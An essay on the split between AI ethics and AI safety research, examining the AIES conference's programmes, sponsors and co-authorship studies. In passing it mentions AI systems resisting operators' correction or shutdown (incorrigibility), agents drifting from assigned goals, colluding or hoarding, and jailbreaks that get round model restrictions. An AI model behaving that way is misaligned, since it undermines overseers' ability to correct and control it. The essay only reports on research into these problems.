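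Stix and Maas adopted the four dimensions and added a question about how long the consequences of today's problems last. Someone who expects much larger changes to overwhelm those consequences will give them little weight. Stix and Maas reply that surveillance, job losses and military uses of AI could all leave a society more vulnerable to later dangers. They think people exaggerate many of the trade-offs between the two kinds of work. A later Lawfare article argues similarly that many of the regulatory steps needed against present harms are also first steps towards controlling advanced systems.

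### Power, money and values

A harder objection is that the quarrel was never mainly about timescales. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) separates assessing a risk from the politics of talking about it. Some critics see choosing which risks to discuss as an exercise of power. Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are not natural allies of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the outlook of people focused on existential risk to eugenics. A clearer account of capabilities and impacts would not answer either complaint.

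Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also find a difference in values. They say safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics research prioritizes those who carry the heaviest burdens. They report that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Someone could agree with a safety researcher on all four dimensions and still make that demand.

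Money probably matters too, but how much is unclear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, say that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges, though they did not study these factors. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats financial interests and competition as contributing causes but warns against making them the whole explanation.

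Prunkl and Whittlestone do discuss moral disagreement, so the point about values is partly theirs, and they never promised to end the dispute. But they say almost nothing about who pays for research or whom governments listen to, which is a real gap. Bristow and colleagues think one of the root differences is whether AI could ever escape human control, which is a factual disagreement of the kind Prunkl and Whittlestone describe well. Clearer language can help people find such a disagreement, but it can't do much for someone who thinks the other side is acting in bad faith.

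Sætra and Danaher's own remedy comes from corporate risk management. They would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. So a critic could accept that extinction is possible and still argue for tolerating the risk for now. But the two sides would immediately disagree about where to put extinction on the grid. Sætra and Danaher say their placements are only illustrative, and they doubt that critics such as Bender, Gebru and Torres would draw a grid at all.

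### New names for the old camps

Häggström would drop "long-term" but keep "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Those names remain valid when forecasts change, and they better match how researchers see themselves. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the division between ethics and safety is often a proxy for the older one between present harms and long-term risks.

Bristow and colleagues criticize both pairs of labels. "Near-term" is inaccurate because discrimination will not go away soon, and it can make people who care about it sound short-sighted. "Long-term" can make its users sound far-sighted. Calling only one side "ethics" is misleading because concern for future generations is also an ethical view. Using "safety" only for extinction suggests that a biased police system is no danger to the people it targets. They also list many groups that fit neither camp, including security professionals, open-source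 developers and regulators.

Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that the near-term and long-term labels can be useful, but objected to giving them too much prominence. Their objection applies equally to the newer labels, "ethics" and "safety". A researcher who says "I study whether agents stay within their permissions" tells colleagues more than one who says "I work on safety".

### Debate or set the disagreement aside?

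Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to discuss their disagreements openly. Stix and Maas instead propose "incompletely theorized agreements", which let people set their disagreements aside and pursue a shared policy. They suggest rules for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. People concerned with current harms might support the last of these because of surveillance today, while people concerned with long-term risks might support it because a future government could use such systems to fix its values permanently.

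Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement nobody has fully thought through can break down when circumstances change. They also warn that if people settle on one policy too early, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. They think the worst outcome would be agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which would discourage debate without producing any policy.

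Such agreements do little to settle disputes over priorities, so the case for open debate is strongest in those disputes. Six years after Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still want researchers to develop a shared vocabulary that separates factual disputes from conflicts of values.

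## How far has AIES brought the two groups together?

AIES clearly publishes work on both AI ethics and AI safety. This doesn't mean that the two groups write papers together, or that those who do discuss what divides their fields. The evidence on co-authorship pools many conferences, so it is of little use for judging AIES in particular. The programmes contain few signs of organised debate between the groups.

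### What has appeared on the programme

In 2018 AIES opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", though the panel's description also listed bias, regulation and lost jobs. The first paper session, the next morning, was on value alignment and included Ryan Carey's paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An incorrigible system resists its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off, which is a central worry in AI safety. The same person chaired the next session, on bias and fairness.

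Long-term work also appeared in later years. At AIES 2022, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone surveyed the potential long-term impacts of AI. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen considered current and near-term AI as an "existential risk factor", something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely. Their paper is hard to place in either group because it links existing systems to existential risk.

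The 2025 conference accepted 238 papers, and AIES's *Program Guide* (2025) gives their titles. The table below counts titles in two ways, leaving out student posters:

- The strict rule counts a title only if it names catastrophe, extinction, existential risk, superintelligence or human-level AI.
- The loose rule counts a title if it names AI safety or one of these subjects of safety research: alignment with human values or preferences, corrigibility, goal drift, sycophancy, jailbreaks, guardrails, adversarial attacks and mechanistic interpretability.

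| Papers | Total | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, in paper sessions | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025, in paper and discussion sessions | 44 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025, all accepted papers | 238 | 0 | 21 |

No titles from 2018 or 2025 meet the strict rule, so the titles don't support the idea that AIES once published papers on catastrophe and then stopped. Under the loose rule, 6 per cent of the session papers qualified in 2018 and 9 per cent in 2025, but there are too few papers to show a trend.

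Most of the 21 papers have little to do with extinction. Eleven mention alignment, and several of those are about whose values a system should follow. For example, Jadie Adams and colleagues adapt a language model to individual users because the usual training reflects only what people prefer on average, according to the abstract (AAAI, 2025). That paper could fit either group's work. Another of the eleven examines spoken English for AI-associated wording. The title closest to the worry about advanced systems is *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Rauno Arike and colleagues. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal.

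Counting by title also misses relevant papers. Saad Alqithami's *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* fits neither rule, but it reports simulations of up to 100 interacting AI agents in which timely interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of the configurations tested. The interventions also reduced inequality among the agents. Collusion between agents is a typical safety problem and inequality a typical ethics one, so this paper is a better example of combined work than most of those the loose rule counts. Other titles are ambiguous, such as *The Stories We Govern By: AI, Risk, and the Power of Imaginaries*, which could cover either kind of risk. The zeros therefore mean only that no title mentioned catastrophe, and some papers may still have discussed it.

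AIES has treated safety topics as worthy of its top awards. One of the four winners listed in *Best Papers Awards* (2025) was about guardrails, the filters that developers put around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. The other three were about AI and oppression, the evaluation of AI ethics, and how people who stutter want companies to govern speech data.

### The 2026 call and its sponsors

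The call for papers for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* lists 29 topics. One is "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", which could also be a topic at a safety workshop. Another is ethics and safety in agents and robots. None mentions catastrophic or existential risk, and "Human-level AI", a topic in the first call, is no longer listed.

The call also especially encourages work "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings". That suits an audit of a welfare agency's software much better than a study of a system nobody has built yet. Safety researchers can still meet the description by studying current agents, and the break-ins of 2026 gave them plenty of material.

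A list of topics shows what the organisers would consider, but the programme depends on what authors submit and reviewers accept. At least one accepted paper had a safety element. *The ii group has two papers accepted*, an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, describes experiments on whether training a model on a set of norms shifts it away from its usual safety behaviour in difficult dilemmas. Training on bad norms also changed the model's actions. One paper can't show how much the new topic affected the programme.

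The workshops held alongside the conference were not about catastrophic risk from AI either. AIES's *Co-located events* (2026) lists one on AI in health care, one on the responsible use of AI in crises such as pandemics and wars, and one on defining "humane AI". The crisis workshop covered disasters, but as events that AI might help manage.

The sponsors have also changed. AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists Google as gold sponsor and IBM as silver, but not the two existential-risk organisations that helped to pay for the first conference in 2018. IBM also sponsored that conference, as did the ethics unit of DeepMind, which Google owns, so the change is fairly small. It is unclear whether the existential-risk organisations lost interest or were not asked again.

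### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller provide the best evidence on collaboration. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442, including 535 from AIES. They classified authors whose papers matched only safety keywords as safety researchers, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as ethics researchers, and the rest as mixed.

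They then built a network in which two authors are linked if they have written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 per cent of links joined authors from the same group, a measure called homophily. If two groups of roughly equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Randomly reassigning the group labels almost never produced so high a figure, so the separation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

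But 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed, and the calculation probably does not treat them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. If there were only two groups, there would be about 277 safety–safety links and 214 ethics–ethics links for every 100 links between the groups. The same-group share would then be 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the published figure. The mixed authors therefore seem to have been either left out or assigned to one of the two groups. If they were left out, the published figure excludes the people most likely to connect the groups.

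The mixed label is also easy to get, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation". A researcher who studies only biased hiring software could get it by describing how they tested the software. Errors like that would tend to make a real divide look smaller. The 83.1 per cent could therefore be too high or too low, though only large errors would make the separation disappear.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-author links separate one author from another. The table shows the percentage of author pairs connected through these links.

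| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasize that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, a real shortfall from the 21.5 per cent that shuffling the labels would give. Yet only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so ethics researchers are on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, probably because the ethics network is sparser. The separation is clearest at three steps, among near collaborators. By seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant.

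Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the two fields together is weaker. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 86.4 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. Prolific authors connect most people in any network like this. Roytburg and Miller also report that the paths through the top 1 per cent disappear once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, all of whom are among the 100 removed.

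None of these results is for AIES alone. Its papers make up 8 per cent of the total, so its authors could be far more or far less mixed than average. Running the same analysis on AIES and FAccT separately would be a good start. Even then, a high rate of collaboration at AIES might only mean that people who already work across the groups like to publish there.

At least two researchers have published on both sides of the divide, though nothing suggests that AIES was the cause. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had a paper at AIES 2025 with Miriam Fahimi and Laura State on using explanations of AI decisions to detect bias. Dori-Hacohen, co-author of the 2022 paper on existential risk factors, returned in 2025 with a paper on detecting inappropriate language in medical teaching.

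### Why the totals differ

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers, including 833 from AIES. Roytburg and Miller collected 583 AIES papers before filtering. Neither AIES count matches the total number of papers the organisers accepted in the relevant years, shown in the table.

| Source | Years | AIES papers |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' acceptances | 2018–2025 | 843 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | From 2018 | 833 |
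| Organisers' acceptances | 2020–2025 | 712 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 583 |
| Organisers' acceptances | 2020–2024 | 474 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give 9 July 2025 as their cutoff, but some of the papers they cite from their collection appeared in the AIES proceedings that October. Their collection must therefore run past that cutoff, which explains why it comes so close to 843.

Roytburg and Miller took their AIES papers from a copy of the dblp database downloaded on 11 October 2025. AAAI posted that year's proceedings four days later, so the 2025 papers are probably absent. Their total is still 109 higher than the number of papers AIES accepted from 2020 to 2024. The extra items are most likely student abstracts and other short pieces, which AIES also prints in its proceedings. If so, their findings leave out the largest AIES conference up to that point, and the two studies cover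 different sets of papers.

### Do the groups debate their differences?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the groups can deal with each other:

- Radical confrontation: people mainly try to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement: people refuse to discuss the differences at all.
- Compartmentalized coexistence: the groups share a venue but do not engage with each other's claims.
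- Critical bridging: people set out where they disagree and work together where they can.

They favour critical bridging, especially on problems that both groups already study. They warn that compartmentalized coexistence looks like unity from outside, while questions that concern both fields go unanswered and each field rediscovers what the other already knows. Signs of such coexistence include parallel panels and a division of labour where one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment.

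They do not say which description fits AIES, and their data can't show which one does. They filed all 833 AIES papers under ethics, including Carey's paper on incorrigibility, together with 937 from FAccT. They took most of the safety papers from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers, because they knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. This classification is good evidence of AIES's reputation, since two specialists thought its proceedings could represent the ethics side, but it makes the collection useless for measuring how mixed AIES is.

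Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar the two sets of papers are. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared these lists year by year. The sets have grown more alike, with safety papers moving towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. Both sets now cover explanations of AI decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Their methods differ more than their topics. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never do. Monitoring a model's written reasoning appears only in the safety papers.

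The growing similarity is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Both fields also now often study language models, which would bring their vocabulary closer even if neither read the other's work. For example, two researchers can both write about jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's restrictions, without ever citing each other.

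Neither study compares near-term with long-term work, however those terms are defined. Both count much work on current systems as safety. Roytburg and Miller's example of a safety paper is about making language models less likely to produce harmful content, and many of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety set are about poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks. An ethics researcher could collaborate with dozens of these safety researchers without meeting anyone who worries about extinction.

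In the 2018 programme, each session ended with a 20-minute panel of its authors, which is a good format for debate. But the organisers had grouped papers by subject, so Carey sat with other people working on values and norms, and the bias researchers had their own panel an hour later. Two years later, Prunkl and Whittlestone asked conferences to host debates about the two groups' disagreements, which is different from holding a panel on each subject.

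The 2025 programme has one session that comes close to bringing the two groups together. "Alignment with Whom?" was a 75-minute discussion of four papers, on teaching language models diverse values, combining conflicting values, using language models to interpret the law, and checking whether guardrails do what experts expect. Its title combines "alignment", a favourite word of safety researchers, with a question typical of ethics researchers. The two panels that year covered competing models of AI governance and the teaching of AI ethics.

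The most direct statement about the divide came in a keynote by Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria. According to the abstract, AI ethics was at risk of disappearing from debates on responsible AI, and the change of emphasis "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk" was worrying. One side's complaint therefore reached the whole conference, but the programme lists no safety researcher to answer it, though people may have argued about it during questions or informally.

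This evidence suggests that the two groups share AIES but mostly work separately, with occasional bridging. The 2026 workshop on "humane AI" shows that the organisers could try something more ambitious. Sixteen researchers, policy people and practitioners, chosen for their complementary perspectives, were due to meet for three hours to draft a shared definition of a disputed term. A similar session on "alignment" or "safety", with half the seats for each group, would be easy to arrange.

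### IASEAI's attempt

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both groups in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention it as a recent example of a community that could combine technical knowledge of safety with a critical understanding of society. Roytburg and Miller, writing for IASEAI's own audience, praise it as a first act of unification but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks.

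One proposal is for IASEAI to create joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. AIES could adopt the same rule. It would certainly increase the number of joint papers, but some researchers would work together only to meet the requirement, and those without a contact in the other field would find it harder to take part.

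IASEAI is still small. A search page for its proceedings lists 58 items, about a quarter of the number of papers AIES accepted in 2025. Those from July 2026 include a paper on protecting privacy with several cooperating AI agents and another on which chores people want robots to do. The privacy paper combines a typical ethics concern with a technical method, but AIES publishes papers like that too. Nobody has yet measured whether IASEAI authors collaborate across the two groups more than AIES authors do.
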